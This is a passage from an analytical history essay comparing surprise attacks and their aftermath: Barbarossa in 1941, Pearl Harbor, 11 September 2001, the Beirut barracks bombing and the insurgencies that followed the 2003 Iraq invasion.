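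The Germans also underestimated the size of the Red Army. They believed it had two million soldiers, when it had more than five million, and they overestimated the number of units near the border by 30 to 50 per cent. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, puts 2.68 million of the 5.5 million Soviet soldiers in the path of the invasion on the first day. Even if the Germans had destroyed every unit there, about half the army would have survived.

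### Why Stalin discounted the warnings

Soviet spies in the German government reported the invasion plans in detail, and Britain and the United States passed on warnings, according to Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy. Stalin insisted that Hitler would not attack before he had conquered England. Asked for his reasons, he mentioned "other sources", which Murphy guesses were private assurances from Hitler (The New York Sun's *Stalin's Bad Days*). Stalin's guess was reasonable, since Germany had lost a war on two fronts in 1918. But he also punished many of the people who brought him warnings, which gave others a reason to keep quiet.

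The same fear affected Soviet defences. Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa* that the regime had executed or imprisoned officers who said the army might have to give ground and defend in depth. Official doctrine required the army to stop an invader at the border and counter-attack at once. Stalin massed troops on the frontier, hoping they would look ready to attack and so deter Hitler. Nobody planned to move factories out of reach, because it had become treasonous to suggest that an enemy might get that far.

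### The losses of the first months

German aircraft struck most of the airfields in the western border districts on the first morning. *The Period 22nd June to 5th August 1941* gives Soviet losses that day as 1,811 aircraft, 1,489 of them on the ground, and calls the attack arguably the largest single blow of its kind, greater than the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Soviet official history gives about 1,200, 800 of them on the ground, according to Military History Visualized's *Soviet Air Force 1941/1942*. Even the lower figure is four times what Egypt lost on the first morning of the 1967 war. By the third day, German pilots could spend most of their time supporting ground troops.

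On the ground, German tanks drove around Soviet armies and closed behind them. Glantz lists three armies surrounded west of Minsk in the first weeks, two at Uman in Ukraine that summer and four near Kiev in September. In October the Germans surrounded eight more around Vyazma and Bryansk, on the way to Moscow. According to Megargee, the Germans took over 600,000 prisoners at Kiev and 685,000 in the October battles. In all, Glantz estimates that the Red Army had lost at least 2.8 million men by 1 October and lost another 1.6 million by the end of December.

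Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff, wrote in his diary on 3 July that "the campaign against Russia has been won inside of fourteen days". He still expected some weeks of fighting against the remaining Soviet forces. Megargee warns that Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, but he had no reason to invent such an embarrassing entry. On 23 July he predicted that German troops would be in Leningrad and Moscow within a month and on the Volga by early October.

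### New divisions faster than Germany could count them

By the time Halder declared victory, the Soviet government had called up another 5.3 million men. By 1 August it had formed 144 new divisions and lost 46, which left it with 401. On 11 August Halder noted that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. He wrote that the new ones were badly armed and often badly led, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen". By Glantz's count, the Soviets raised the equivalent of 821 divisions between the invasion and the end of the year, and lost 229.

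These troops achieved little at first. The Soviet high command ordered repeated counter-attacks from June to September, and nearly all failed. Glantz argues that it overrated its own troops and underrated the Germans. The failed offensive around Smolensk in late August and September badly weakened the armies in front of Moscow, which contributed to the October disaster. But Germany also lost soldiers and vehicles in these attacks that it could not easily replace. By 1 November the German army in the east had lost 686,000 men, a fifth of those it had committed, and 65 per cent of its tanks. The German high command estimated that the army's 136 divisions were equivalent to 83 at full strength.

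Distance increased these losses. The objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the border, several times the distance from Sedan to the Channel, and most German soldiers went on foot. Soviet railways used a different gauge, so the army relied on lorries, and a quarter or more of its vehicles broke down in the first month. Meanwhile, the Soviets were retreating towards their own depots and recruits.

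### Command, factories and foreign aid

The Soviet leadership nearly failed at the start. Stalin held constant meetings for several days, but by 28 June the defeats had overwhelmed him and he withdrew to a house outside Moscow. When senior colleagues came to propose a war cabinet, he seems to have thought they had come to arrest him. They formed the cabinet on 30 June with Stalin at its head. No general or rival party leader tried to replace him, and the formal administration kept working, though it was planning production for factories the Germans had already taken.

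Individual ministers did much of the urgent work by ignoring the plans. Harrison calls the evacuation of industry "an act of inspired improvisation". Workers loaded the machinery of the big arms factories onto trains and rebuilt the plants in the Urals and western Siberia, where housing, food and electricity were short. Ordinary factories switched to making weapons, often without waiting for orders from Moscow. Average monthly output of tanks rose from 300 in the first half of 1941 to 800 in the second, and output of guns and mortars rose from nearly 4,000 to 12,000.

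Output fell sharply while so many factories were being moved. Aircraft production halved between the third and fourth quarters of the year, and in December the factories delivered only 39 per cent of the planned number. Supplies of coal and electricity had dropped by a third. The Soviets fought the battle for Moscow largely with what they had made before the factories moved and what the remaining factories could produce.

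Foreign aid came too late to decide that battle. The United States extended $1 billion in credit in November 1941, and Allied supplies added about 5 per cent to Soviet national output in 1942 and 10 per cent in each of the next two years, according to *The USSR and Total War* (Harrison, 2005). This aid mattered more than its size may suggest, because the Soviet population was already living below subsistence. Stalin told Nikita Khrushchev several times that the country would have lost without it. When Stalin learned in 1941 that Japan did not intend to attack, he also released troops from Siberia to defend Moscow.

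The Germans began their offensive against Moscow in early October. Autumn rain turned the roads to mud for weeks, and the November advance stalled for lack of men, fuel and winter clothing. German intelligence reported that the Soviets were exhausted too. On 5 December the Red Army counter-attacked, outnumbering the Germans two to one where it struck, and drove them back from the city.

### A war with no terms of surrender

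Hitler told his senior commanders in March 1941 that this would be a war of extermination. He wanted Communist officials and educated people killed, and the usual rules for the treatment of prisoners would not apply. Megargee finds no documents from the time that show any commander objecting. On 8 July Halder recorded that Hitler wanted to "dispose fully" of the people of Moscow and Leningrad, so that Germany would not have to feed them in the winter (*German general's diary reveals Hitler's plans for Russia* (2009)). German soldiers and police shot Jews and Communists, and huge numbers of prisoners of war died of hunger, cold and disease.

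Hitler offered the Soviet government nothing like the terms that Denmark and France had accepted in 1940, and he had little to offer most Soviet citizens. Some people in the Baltic states and western Ukraine welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin, but the occupiers gave them no real self-government.

Harrison's 2005 study turns this into a formal argument. In his model, each person chooses between serving the war effort and looking after himself. Those who look after themselves steal food and supplies to survive, and may also seize land or equipment, hoping that a victorious enemy will let them keep it. While thieves are few, theft soon stops being worthwhile because there is less left to take and the police can catch them, so their numbers settle at a low level. But each extra thief lowers production and makes defeat more likely. Beyond a threshold that Harrison calls the "point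 of collapse", more and more people find that they gain less by serving the country than by preparing for its defeat, and the war effort breaks down.

The loss of territory in 1941 and 1942 brought the Soviet Union closer to that threshold. Farmers secretly agreed how to divide the collective fields when the Germans came, and millions of encircled soldiers surrendered against orders. But Hitler offered Russian peasants no land, so they had little to gain by siding with the Germans. In the north Caucasus, where the Germans let some collective farms be broken up, more people collaborated. This is the best evidence that a milder occupation might have won Germany more support.

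It is hard to tell how much German extermination stiffened Soviet resistance, because Stalin was also punishing surrender and retreat. In August 1941 he ordered penalties for the families of soldiers who let themselves be captured, and in July 1942 he stationed police behind the lines to shoot men who retreated without orders. The government raised the 144 divisions of July before most Soviet citizens could have known how the Germans treated prisoners, so German policy explains little about why the state survived the first weeks. It probably explains much about why the population did not turn against the state later.

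The invasion also led to partisan resistance behind the German front. Many of the partisan groups that the Communist Party organised in 1941 did not survive the first winter. Others were formed by soldiers left behind by the encirclements, Jews who had escaped the massacres and villagers whose homes the Germans had burned. From 1942 young people joined them to avoid deportation to German factories. In May 1942 Moscow set up a central staff to direct the partisans by radio, which brought many of them into an organised resistance.

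### How close the blow came

The invasion came closer to destroying the Soviet state than most people realise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*. The usual argument is that the Germans would have taken Moscow before the autumn mud if Hitler had gone straight for it. Halder and other generals wanted to attack the city in August 1941, but Hitler first sent half of the central army group's tanks south to surround Kiev. *What were the main reasons for the German defeat in the East?* traces the post-war German account of the defeat to a memorandum drafted in November 1945 by Halder, who was defending his own advice.

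Glantz rejects the argument. An attack in September would have met Soviet armies that had not yet worn themselves out at Smolensk, and it would have left more than 600,000 Soviet soldiers around Kiev on the Germans' flank. At best, he thinks, the Germans would have reached Moscow after mid-October, just as the rain began. If they had entered the city, Stalin would probably have made them fight for every street, as he did at Stalingrad a year later, and they would have had to spend the winter there.

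His points about the flank and the weather are strong. He is less convincing when he says the ten reserve armies that saved Moscow would have been ready a month earlier, because by his own account the Soviets fielded them in November and December. He also treats the loss of the city as a military problem, when it might have been a political one. In mid-October, when government offices moved east to Kuibyshev and people wrongly believed that Stalin had gone too, crowds in Moscow rioted and looted. If Harrison is right that people's choices depended on whether they expected defeat, losing the capital could have done damage that a count of reserve armies doesn't measure, though nobody can say how much.

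Harrison also thinks the Soviet economy came nearer to collapse in 1942 than in 1941. By then the danger came from hunger, lost farmland and a year of enormous casualties, the kind of damage a strategy of exhaustion relies on. Germany might have won a long war against the Soviet Union alone, but it had little chance of winning as its generals had planned, because the armies they set out to destroy in the first weeks were only half of the Red Army.

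Germany hit most of what it aimed at in those weeks, but organised resistance never stopped. Stalin had the authority to end it, and he may have tried. Harrison's 1992 study reports that on 7 October 1941 he tried to obtain peace from Hitler by giving up the Baltic states, Belorussia, Moldavia and part of Ukraine. The evidence is Marshal Georgy Zhukov's recollection, and Stalin may only have been trying to gain time, but no peace resulted. Ten years after the invasion, Soviet troops were occupying eastern Germany.

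## Attacks that mobilised their victim: Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001

Less than six months after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, his ally Japan attacked the United States. Hitler had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, but Japan's leaders knew that the United States would not, and hoped it would decide that the war was not worth fighting. Al-Qaeda, the militant Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, had a similar hope when its members flew airliners into buildings in New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Both times the United States went to war within a month, and each time only one member of Congress voted against it.

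### Japan's theory of victory

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could strike at Malaya and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia). President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets, and his officials used the freeze to stop all oil sales to Japan. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of that from the United States, and had enough in reserve for two years at most. The American government wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before trade resumed. Japanese leaders thought withdrawing would end their country's position as a great power, and decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies instead.

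Japan's leaders also thought that time was against them. In July 1940 Congress had ordered 18 aircraft carriers and nearly 200 other warships. Japanese planners calculated that their navy would fall from 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941 to 30 per cent in 1944. According to War on the Rocks, attackers often believe they can land a knock-out first blow if they strike within a window of opportunity, as the Germans did after Stalin's purges. Japan did have such a window, but its leaders did not expect a knock-out. In a paper for a conference with the emperor on 6 September 1941, officials wrote that it would be "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States". They hoped that Japanese conquests in South-East Asia, or a German victory over Britain, would change American public opinion. Meanwhile Japan would fortify the islands of the central and south-western Pacific,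 and the Americans would tire of losing lives to take each one.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. He planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, to keep the Pacific Fleet out of the way for at least six months while Japan took what it needed further south. He also wrote in January 1941 that he hoped losing the fleet would break American morale. Other officers were more confident of this, and one rear admiral thought a nation of immigrants would lose the will to fight after one severe blow. Japan's leaders debated the decision for months but avoided discussing openly what would happen if they lost. Their hopes also depended on Germany, but the Red Army began its counter-attack outside Moscow two days before Pearl Harbor.

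### What the attack hit and what it missed

On the morning of 7 December 1941, about 350 Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in two waves. In *Reassessing Pearl Harbor*, the political scientist John Mueller (1995) counts 2,403 people killed, 188 aircraft destroyed and about a fifth of the 101 ships in the harbour hit, including all eight battleships. None of the Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers was there. The Japanese pilots did not attack the full oil tanks beside the harbour, did little damage to the repair yards and hit none of the four submarines.

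Three of the battleships, the *Pennsylvania*, *Maryland* and *Tennessee*, were ready for action by 20 December. Divers spent about 20,000 hours under water on the wrecks, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-Attack Ship Salvage*. Salvage crews refloated the *Nevada*, *California* and *West Virginia* in the first half of 1942, and shipyards rebuilt them, with the last, the *West Virginia*, ready in July 1944. Only the *Arizona* and the *Oklahoma* never sailed again under their own power. Five of the six American battleships that helped to defeat the Japanese fleet at Leyte Gulf in October 1944 had been damaged at Pearl Harbor.

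Surprise may even have saved some of these ships. The water at Pearl Harbor was at most about 12 metres deep, so salvage crews could reach a sunken battleship. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took over the fleet three weeks later, thought that with more warning the battleships would have gone out to look for the faster Japanese carriers and would have been sunk in deep water, killing thousands more men.

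Mueller calls the attack on Pearl Harbor a military "inconvenience". He argues that it barely delayed the Americans, because their plan to relieve the Philippines would have taken six to nine months even with an intact fleet, and they had too few carriers and destroyers to attempt it. The historian Gordon Prange thought the Japanese made a serious mistake by leaving the base and the carriers intact. If they had wrecked the base, the fleet would have had to operate from the American west coast, roughly 3,000 miles further from the war. Prange is probably right that this would have delayed the Americans by months, but it is less likely to have changed the result. Mueller quotes the naval historian H. P. Willmott's estimate that if the attack had sunk every major ship in the U.S. Navy, the Americans could still have assembled a larger fleet than Japan's by mid-1944.

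### Why surprise usually works at first

American code-breakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages since 1940, and on 27 November 1941 Washington sent a war warning to its commanders in the Pacific. According to *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, the seminal study of why this did not help is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter separated signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around it. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report where ships lay in the harbour. The request was harder to recognise as a clue then than it is now, because Japan was also collecting information about other ports and Washington had good evidence of coming attacks on Malaya, Thailand and the Philippines. Commanders in Hawaii expected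 sabotage, so they parked their aircraft close together to guard them, which left them more vulnerable to bombing.

Mueller describes another kind of mistake, made by an American war planner. He did not expect an attack on Pearl Harbor because he thought the fleet was too weak to interfere further south, so Japan had no need to attack it. He was probably right about the fleet, but this led him to the wrong prediction. Many Americans also had a low opinion of Japan's forces, and after the attack some members of the government suspected that Germany had planned it.

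Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks happen because political leaders do not believe their intelligence services' warnings. Leaders often have reasons for doubt. An alert costs money, may provoke the enemy, and makes the next warning less credible if nothing happens. Israel went on alert in May 1973 when Egypt seemed about to attack, and no attack came. That October, its leaders hesitated and called up the reserves too late. An attacker can also wait until the victim relaxes.

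Wohlstetter came close to the same view in a later essay on the Cuban missile crisis, where she wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Both accounts are subject to a selection effect, because they start from warnings that leaders ignored. When a government heeds a warning and the attacker calls off the operation, historians have much less to study. There is good evidence that determined attackers can usually surprise a victim who has had warnings, but it doesn't show how often warnings prevent an attack.

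This advantage can disappear within hours. On 11 September 2001 the passengers on the fourth hijacked aircraft learned by telephone that other planes had already hit buildings. SKMurphy thinks this is why they attacked the hijackers. The hijackers crashed the aircraft in a field in Pennsylvania, short of its target in Washington.

### Opinion and Congress in 1941

Americans disagreed about the war in Europe until the attack on Pearl Harbor. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended compulsory military service by a single vote. In October, according to polls reprinted by Teaching American History, 46 per cent wanted to let American merchant ships carry war materials to Britain and 40 per cent did not. They disagreed less about Japan. Gallup found in late November that 52 per cent expected war with Japan in the near future, and since July about two-thirds had been willing to risk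 war to stop Japan from growing stronger.

If Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies, Roosevelt might not have been able to get a declaration of war, because he would have had to ask Congress to send Americans to die for Singapore or Java. His adviser Harry Hopkins remembered that this had worried Roosevelt for a year, and that the attack on American territory came almost as a relief to him. On 8 December the Senate voted for war unanimously, and in the House only Jeannette Rankin, a pacifist from Montana, voted against it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In the following days 97 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved, although 65 per cent expected a difficult war and 51 per cent a long one.

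The debate changed as quickly as the votes. Before the attack, supporters of intervention had made moral arguments to persuade the public. The Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *Pearl Harbor and Nation Construction*, which analyses speeches and articles printed in the Congressional Record, finds that the speeches and articles of 8 and 9 December were openly warlike and meant to drive out dissent. Mueller thinks this change harmed the country. In his view, the United States might have worn Japan down with embargoes and harassment, as it later contained the Soviet Union, but nobody could propose this after 7 December.

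The National Interest's *Why Japan Failed at Pearl Harbor* suggests that an attack limited to the Philippines, then an American possession, would have angered the American public far less, because few Americans could find the islands on a map. This is plausible, but many of the thousands of American soldiers stationed there would have died. An attack on the British and Dutch colonies alone would have been a better test of American resolve. Japan's naval leaders ruled it out because they were certain the United States would fight for Britain, and did not understand how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get a declaration of war.

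### War production and the end of Japan's plan

By May 1942 Japan had taken Malaya, Singapore, the Dutch East Indies and most of the Philippines, so Yamamoto had the six months of victories he had predicted. In June the Americans sank four of his carriers near Midway, and in August they began their first land offensive, at Guadalcanal.

American factories then outproduced Japan by a margin that no defensive perimeter could survive:

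| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft built in 1942 | 47,836 | 8,861 |
| Military aircraft built in 1943 | about 86,000 | 16,693 |

Mueller estimates that American factories, working at the 1942 rate, could replace all the aircraft lost at Pearl Harbor in less than three days. The U.S. Navy added 18 large aircraft carriers, 8 battleships, 352 destroyers and 203 submarines during the war. The attack was only part of the reason, because Congress had ordered many of the ships in 1940, and the first new battleships were nearly finished in December 1941. The attack did let the government use this production more freely and for longer. The Soviet recovery of 1941 had also depended on factories out of the invader's reach, but American workers did not have to move theirs.

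Japan planned to inflict heavy losses on the Americans at each island, and it did. Mueller puts American deaths at about 1,000 on Tarawa, 6,000 on Iwo Jima and 12,000 on Okinawa. But the Americans kept advancing, and from January 1943 Roosevelt publicly demanded unconditional surrender.

At Pearl Harbor, Japan hit the battleships it aimed at and gained the time it wanted, but the attack did not break American morale as Yamamoto had hoped it would. American garrisons surrendered in the Philippines and on Guam and Wake Island, but the United States fought on. Roosevelt and Congress had the authority to make peace, and the attack left them with no political reason to do so. Emperor Hirohito ordered his forces to stop fighting in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, and American troops were still occupying Japan ten years after the attack.

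### What al-Qaeda expected

Bin Laden set out the first of his two theories in his 1996 declaration of war. He demanded that American troops leave Saudi Arabia, and mocked the United States for leaving Lebanon after the Beirut bombing of 1983 and Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. He concluded that Americans withdraw when enough of them die. Without American support, he thought, the Arab governments he wanted to overthrow would fall.

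The second theory is that bin Laden wanted to draw the United States into long and expensive wars, as the Soviet Union had been drawn into Afghanistan. The best-known evidence is his video message of October 2004, in which he spoke of bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy and compared al-Qaeda's small costs with Washington's enormous ones. By then American troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for three years and in Iraq for 18 months, so he may have been claiming to have planned a result he had not wanted.

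The other evidence is mixed. Two days before the attack, al-Qaeda assassins killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, the most capable commander fighting the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden. This suggests that bin Laden expected trouble in Afghanistan. But Nelly Lahoud, who studied the papers that American forces took from his house in 2011, concludes that he did not foresee a war. He expected Americans to protest in the streets, as they had over Vietnam, until their government left the Muslim world. The papers are more reliable than a propaganda video, so the first theory was probably the main one.

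### The American response in 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers took control of four airliners and killed 2,977 people. They destroyed the two towers of the World Trade Center and damaged the Pentagon. The government had received many warnings that al-Qaeda was planning an attack, including a briefing for President George W. Bush on 6 August headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) notes that legal and cultural barriers kept U.S. foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they knew in time.

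On 12 September NATO, the American-led alliance, for the first time invoked Article 5 of its treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Two days later Congress authorised Bush to use force against those who had carried out or aided the attack and anyone who had sheltered them. The vote was 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. In a Gallup poll on 21 and 22 September, 89 per cent of Americans wanted military action and 7 per cent did not. American and British forces began air and missile strikes on Afghanistan on 7 October, 26 days after the attack.

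### Does the cost of the later wars count as a success?

Al-Qaeda spent about half a million dollars on the 11 September attack. Researchers at Brown University estimated in 2021 that the wars that followed had cost the United States about $8 trillion, including the future care of veterans. If bin Laden aimed only to make the United States spend heavily, the attack was one of the most successful ever. The wars also killed more than 7,000 American service members and hundreds of thousands of other people.

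But a cost to the victim is a victory for the attacker only if it brings him closer to what he wanted. The United States did move nearly all its troops out of Saudi Arabia in 2003, but it sent far larger forces to neighbouring Iraq and kept bases in Kuwait and Qatar. No Arab government fell to al-Qaeda. The network lost its camps within three months of the attacks, and American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011. The $8 trillion was also a small share of American output over those 20 years, and the United States was in no danger of going bankrupt.

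Much of the cost came from invading Iraq, which had no part in the attack. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that whether a surprise becomes strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to react. Bin Laden could not have forced Bush to invade Iraq, though without 11 September Bush would have found it much harder to win support for the invasion. Al-Qaeda can therefore claim to have done the United States lasting harm, mostly with the help of American decisions, but not to have won.

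The hijackers hit three of their four targets. Apart from the losses at the Pentagon, the American armed forces were untouched. Only Bush and Congress had the authority to give bin Laden what he wanted, and the attack made it politically impossible for them to do so. Ten years later, American troops were fighting in Afghanistan against an insurgency that had grown after the Taliban's fall.

### Why an attack can unite a divided country, and why Beirut did not

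Each attack settled an argument that politicians had failed to settle. Before December 1941, opponents of war could say that Japan and Germany would leave the United States alone if it left them alone. After the attack that was no longer believable, so people who had disagreed about the danger could agree on a response. Americans knew who had attacked them, and they still had the army, factories and money to fight back. A negotiated peace also looked worse, because Japanese diplomats had still been negotiating in Washington on the morning of the attack, and few Americans would have trusted a promise from the same government a week later.

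Anger also helped to mobilise Americans. PEN America's *Cultures of War*, an extract from a book by the historian John Dower, describes the moral outrage and thirst for revenge that both attacks caused. In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) examines surprise attacks that states planned between 1950 and 1990. The attackers usually caught their victims unprepared but rarely achieved their strategic aims, and the most damaging surprises led to especially bloody wars. Helfstein explains this with prospect theory, which holds that people who have just suffered a loss take bigger risks to recover it, so victims fight back even when their chances have become worse. The finding rests on a small number of cases, and states may keep their biggest surprises for their biggest wars, which would be bloody anyway. Egypt's 1973 attack also led to a bloody war, but Egypt eventually got Sinai back. Still, the pattern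 is the opposite of what an attacker relying on shock to end resistance would expect.

The Beirut bombing is the hardest case for this account. American Marines had joined a peacekeeping force in Lebanon in 1982, during the country's civil war. On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into their barracks and killed 241 American service members. Another killed 58 French soldiers a few minutes later. The attack was highly visible and left American military power intact. President Ronald Reagan promised to keep the Marines in Lebanon, but in February 1984 he ordered them back to their ships.

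One difference is that the United States did not know whom to punish. A group calling itself Islamic Jihad claimed responsibility, and American officials suspected militants backed by Iran, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said years later that the government still did not know for certain who did it. According to the Atlantic Council, the Reagan administration was deeply divided over how to respond. A second difference, which probably mattered more, is that the United States could withdraw its Marines from Lebanon in a way that it could not withdraw from Hawaii or New York. Few Americans thought their own safety depended on Lebanon, and support for the mission had been weak before the bombing.

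The bombers wanted foreign troops out of Lebanon, and the troops left. Reagan had the authority to end the mission and did so, and ten years later the Marines had not returned. By the ten-year test, this attack, which took few resources and had a limited aim, did better than Pearl Harbor. The Atlantic Council notes that it also helped persuade bin Laden that the United States lacked resolve. He seems to have taken the withdrawal as evidence of what Americans were like in general, but it depended heavily on how little they had at stake in Beirut.

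Unity after an attack on home ground does not last for ever either. Gallup found that Americans supported the wars in Korea and Vietnam at first and turned against them after serious setbacks. Japan's leaders therefore had reason to think that Americans could tire of a war, but attacking Pearl Harbor was the way of starting one most likely to delay that.

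## Swift victory, long insurgency: Iraq in 2003 and Afghanistan in 2001

Within 19 months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. The Taliban gave up its last city two months after the bombing began, and Baghdad fell three weeks into the invasion. Few Americans died in either campaign. But insurgents were soon fighting the occupiers and the new governments in both countries, and in Afghanistan they won.

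### Three weeks to Baghdad

President Bush justified the invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein, the country's ruler since 1979, was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterward. The war began with an attempt to kill Saddam. On 19 March 2003 the CIA received reports that he was at Dora Farms, an estate on the edge of Baghdad, and Bush ordered an immediate attack. Shortly before dawn on 20 March, two stealth aircraft bombed the estate, and ships fired about 40 cruise missiles at it and other targets. Saddam survived. Human Rights Watch later counted 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion and found that none had killed the intended person.

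The ground troops won anyway. They crossed from Kuwait, sent armoured columns into Baghdad on 5 and 7 April, and controlled the centre on 9 April. *Iraq Index* (O'Hanlon and Kamp, 2005) counts 139 American military deaths in March and April.

Most Iraqi soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, often with their weapons, rather than surrender or fight to the end. Saddam and his ministers hid, so nobody signed a surrender. Looters stripped ministries and hospitals. In *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the Army's own history of the conflict, Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues conclude that the invasion force could beat Iraq's decrepit army but could not fill the void when the state collapsed.

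### The two orders of May 2003

L. Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, arrived on 12 May to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. According to RAND, an American research institute, he held full executive, legislative and judicial power, and his instructions from Washington were quite general.

On 16 May Bremer issued Coalition Provisional Authority Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society*. It barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs and removed full party members from the upper management of ministries, universities and hospitals. He justified the order by saying that Baathist networks in the administration intimidated Iraqis and endangered the occupying troops.

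A week later Bremer dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), this second order, classed anyone who had held the rank of colonel or above as a senior Baathist, who lost his pension unless he could prove otherwise. Several hundred thousand people, many with military training, were out of work. After protests by former soldiers, Bremer agreed in June to pay most of them a monthly allowance.

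### The growth of the insurgency

The best attack counts come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. Its report *DOD Should Provide Congress and the American Public with Monthly Data* (2007) covers the later years. The earlier figures below are rough calculations from a press report on GAO data, which Açık Radyo reposted as *Report Says Number of Attacks by Insurgents in Iraq Increases*.

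| Month | Attacks per day |
|---|---|
| July or August 2003 | about 17 |
| March 2004 | about 33 |
| December 2005 | about 80 |
| October 2006 | about 180 |
| August 2007 | 123 |

The true number of attacks was probably higher, since GAO warns that the military missed some against Iraqi civilians and police, especially where it had few troops. O'Hanlon and Kamp report that 2,170 American service members had died by late December 2005, and they cite Iraq Body Count's figure of 27,600 to 31,100 Iraqi civilian deaths.

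American soldiers found Saddam hiding in a hole near his home town of Tikrit and captured him on 13 December 2003. American deaths fell from 40 that month to about 20 in February, the lowest monthly figure of the war until then. The capture might have seemed to have worked until April, when Sunni insurgents and a Shia militia rose in several cities at once and 135 Americans died. Saddam had been on the run for eight months before his capture, and many of the people fighting the Americans had never taken orders from him. Some, like the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, had been his enemies.

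### Why the victory did not end the fighting

Writers on Iraq have offered at least six explanations for the insurgency. Several appear in the Army's history, which draws on nearly 30,000 pages of declassified documents but, according to the U.S. Army War College Press, is told mainly from the viewpoint of the commanders in Baghdad. General Raymond Odierno, who commissioned it in 2013, had led the division that captured Saddam. The history may therefore blame civilians such as Bremer too readily, though it also criticises generals for misreading the war. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Releases New Iraq War History* (2019) notes that the history did not come from the offices that normally write them. Musings on Iraq's *Review The U.S. Army In The Iraq War* (2021) says the Army delayed it for years and then tried to bury it, preferring to think about wars against major powers.

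The shortage of American troops explains the looting in Iraq better than it explains why Iraqis took up arms. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress before the war that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. According to Rayburn and colleagues, planners deliberately kept the force small because they trusted American technology and expected many Iraqis to welcome it. More troops could have guarded ministries and arms depots in April 2003. In 2007 Bush sent about 30,000 more, for a total of about 160,000, and attacks fell from about 180 a day in June to 123 in August. But the force was not much larger than the one that occupied Iraq in 2003, and by then many Sunni tribes had stopped fighting the Americans and were accepting American pay to fight al-Qaeda. In Afghanistan, a much smaller American force met little resistance in 2002.

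Rayburn and colleagues think the two orders made the situation "far worse". Bremer defended disbanding the army by arguing that it had already dissolved itself, and that recalling its mostly Sunni officers would have alienated the Shia and the Kurds, who had suffered most under them. The soldiers had indeed gone home before he arrived, but the Americans could have called many of them back, and by formally disbanding the army they signalled to its officers that they had no future in the new state. Still, keeping the old army might not have been the simple remedy that critics imagine. When American commanders recruited former soldiers to secure Fallujah in 2004, many of them joined the insurgents.

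**Weapons and trained men at large.** Roadside bombs killed no Americans before July 2003. That November they killed 20, and by the end of 2005 they accounted for 30 per cent of all American deaths in O'Hanlon and Kamp's count. Many insurgents made them from shells taken from Saddam's unguarded depots. This explains how a few thousand fighters could do so much damage, but not who chose to fight. Kurds in the north were also well armed but hardly attacked the Americans.

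**Sectarian exclusion.** Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, had dominated the old state, and the insurgency was strongest where they lived. Most of them boycotted the election of January 2005, which left them with little say in the new constitution. In the Army's account, this handed power to Shia Islamist parties, whose militias responded to Sunni terrorism with terrorism of their own. American leaders thought for too long that Iraqis were fighting mainly to expel foreigners, when many were fighting each other for power. Sectarian exclusion fits the Sunni tribes' later change of side well, but it fits Sadr's militia poorly, since the Shia were gaining power when it rebelled.

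Foreigners made the war in Iraq deadlier but did not start most of it. Iran armed Shia militias, and foreign volunteers, many of whom came through Syria, carried out many of the suicide bombings. But a senior American officer quoted in the press report on the audit called almost all the insurgent groups "an intrinsic part of Iraq's population".

Saddam Hussein's preparations before the war probably helped the insurgents by accident. He had spread weapons around the country, and during the invasion the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia loyal to the regime, wore civilian clothes to ambush American supply columns. Some American officers concluded that he had planned an insurgency all along. But the Iraqi Perspectives Project, an American military study of captured documents and leaders, found no national plan for guerrilla war after a defeat, and the Fedayeen seem to have been meant chiefly for suppressing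 revolts.

The collapse of the state and the exclusion of the Sunnis best explain Iraq's insurgency. The collapse let every armed group organise, and exclusion gave the Sunnis, the old ruling minority, a reason to do so. The two orders made what had been a temporary collapse official policy. A larger force might have contained the violence in 2003, but it would still have needed a government that Sunnis could accept.

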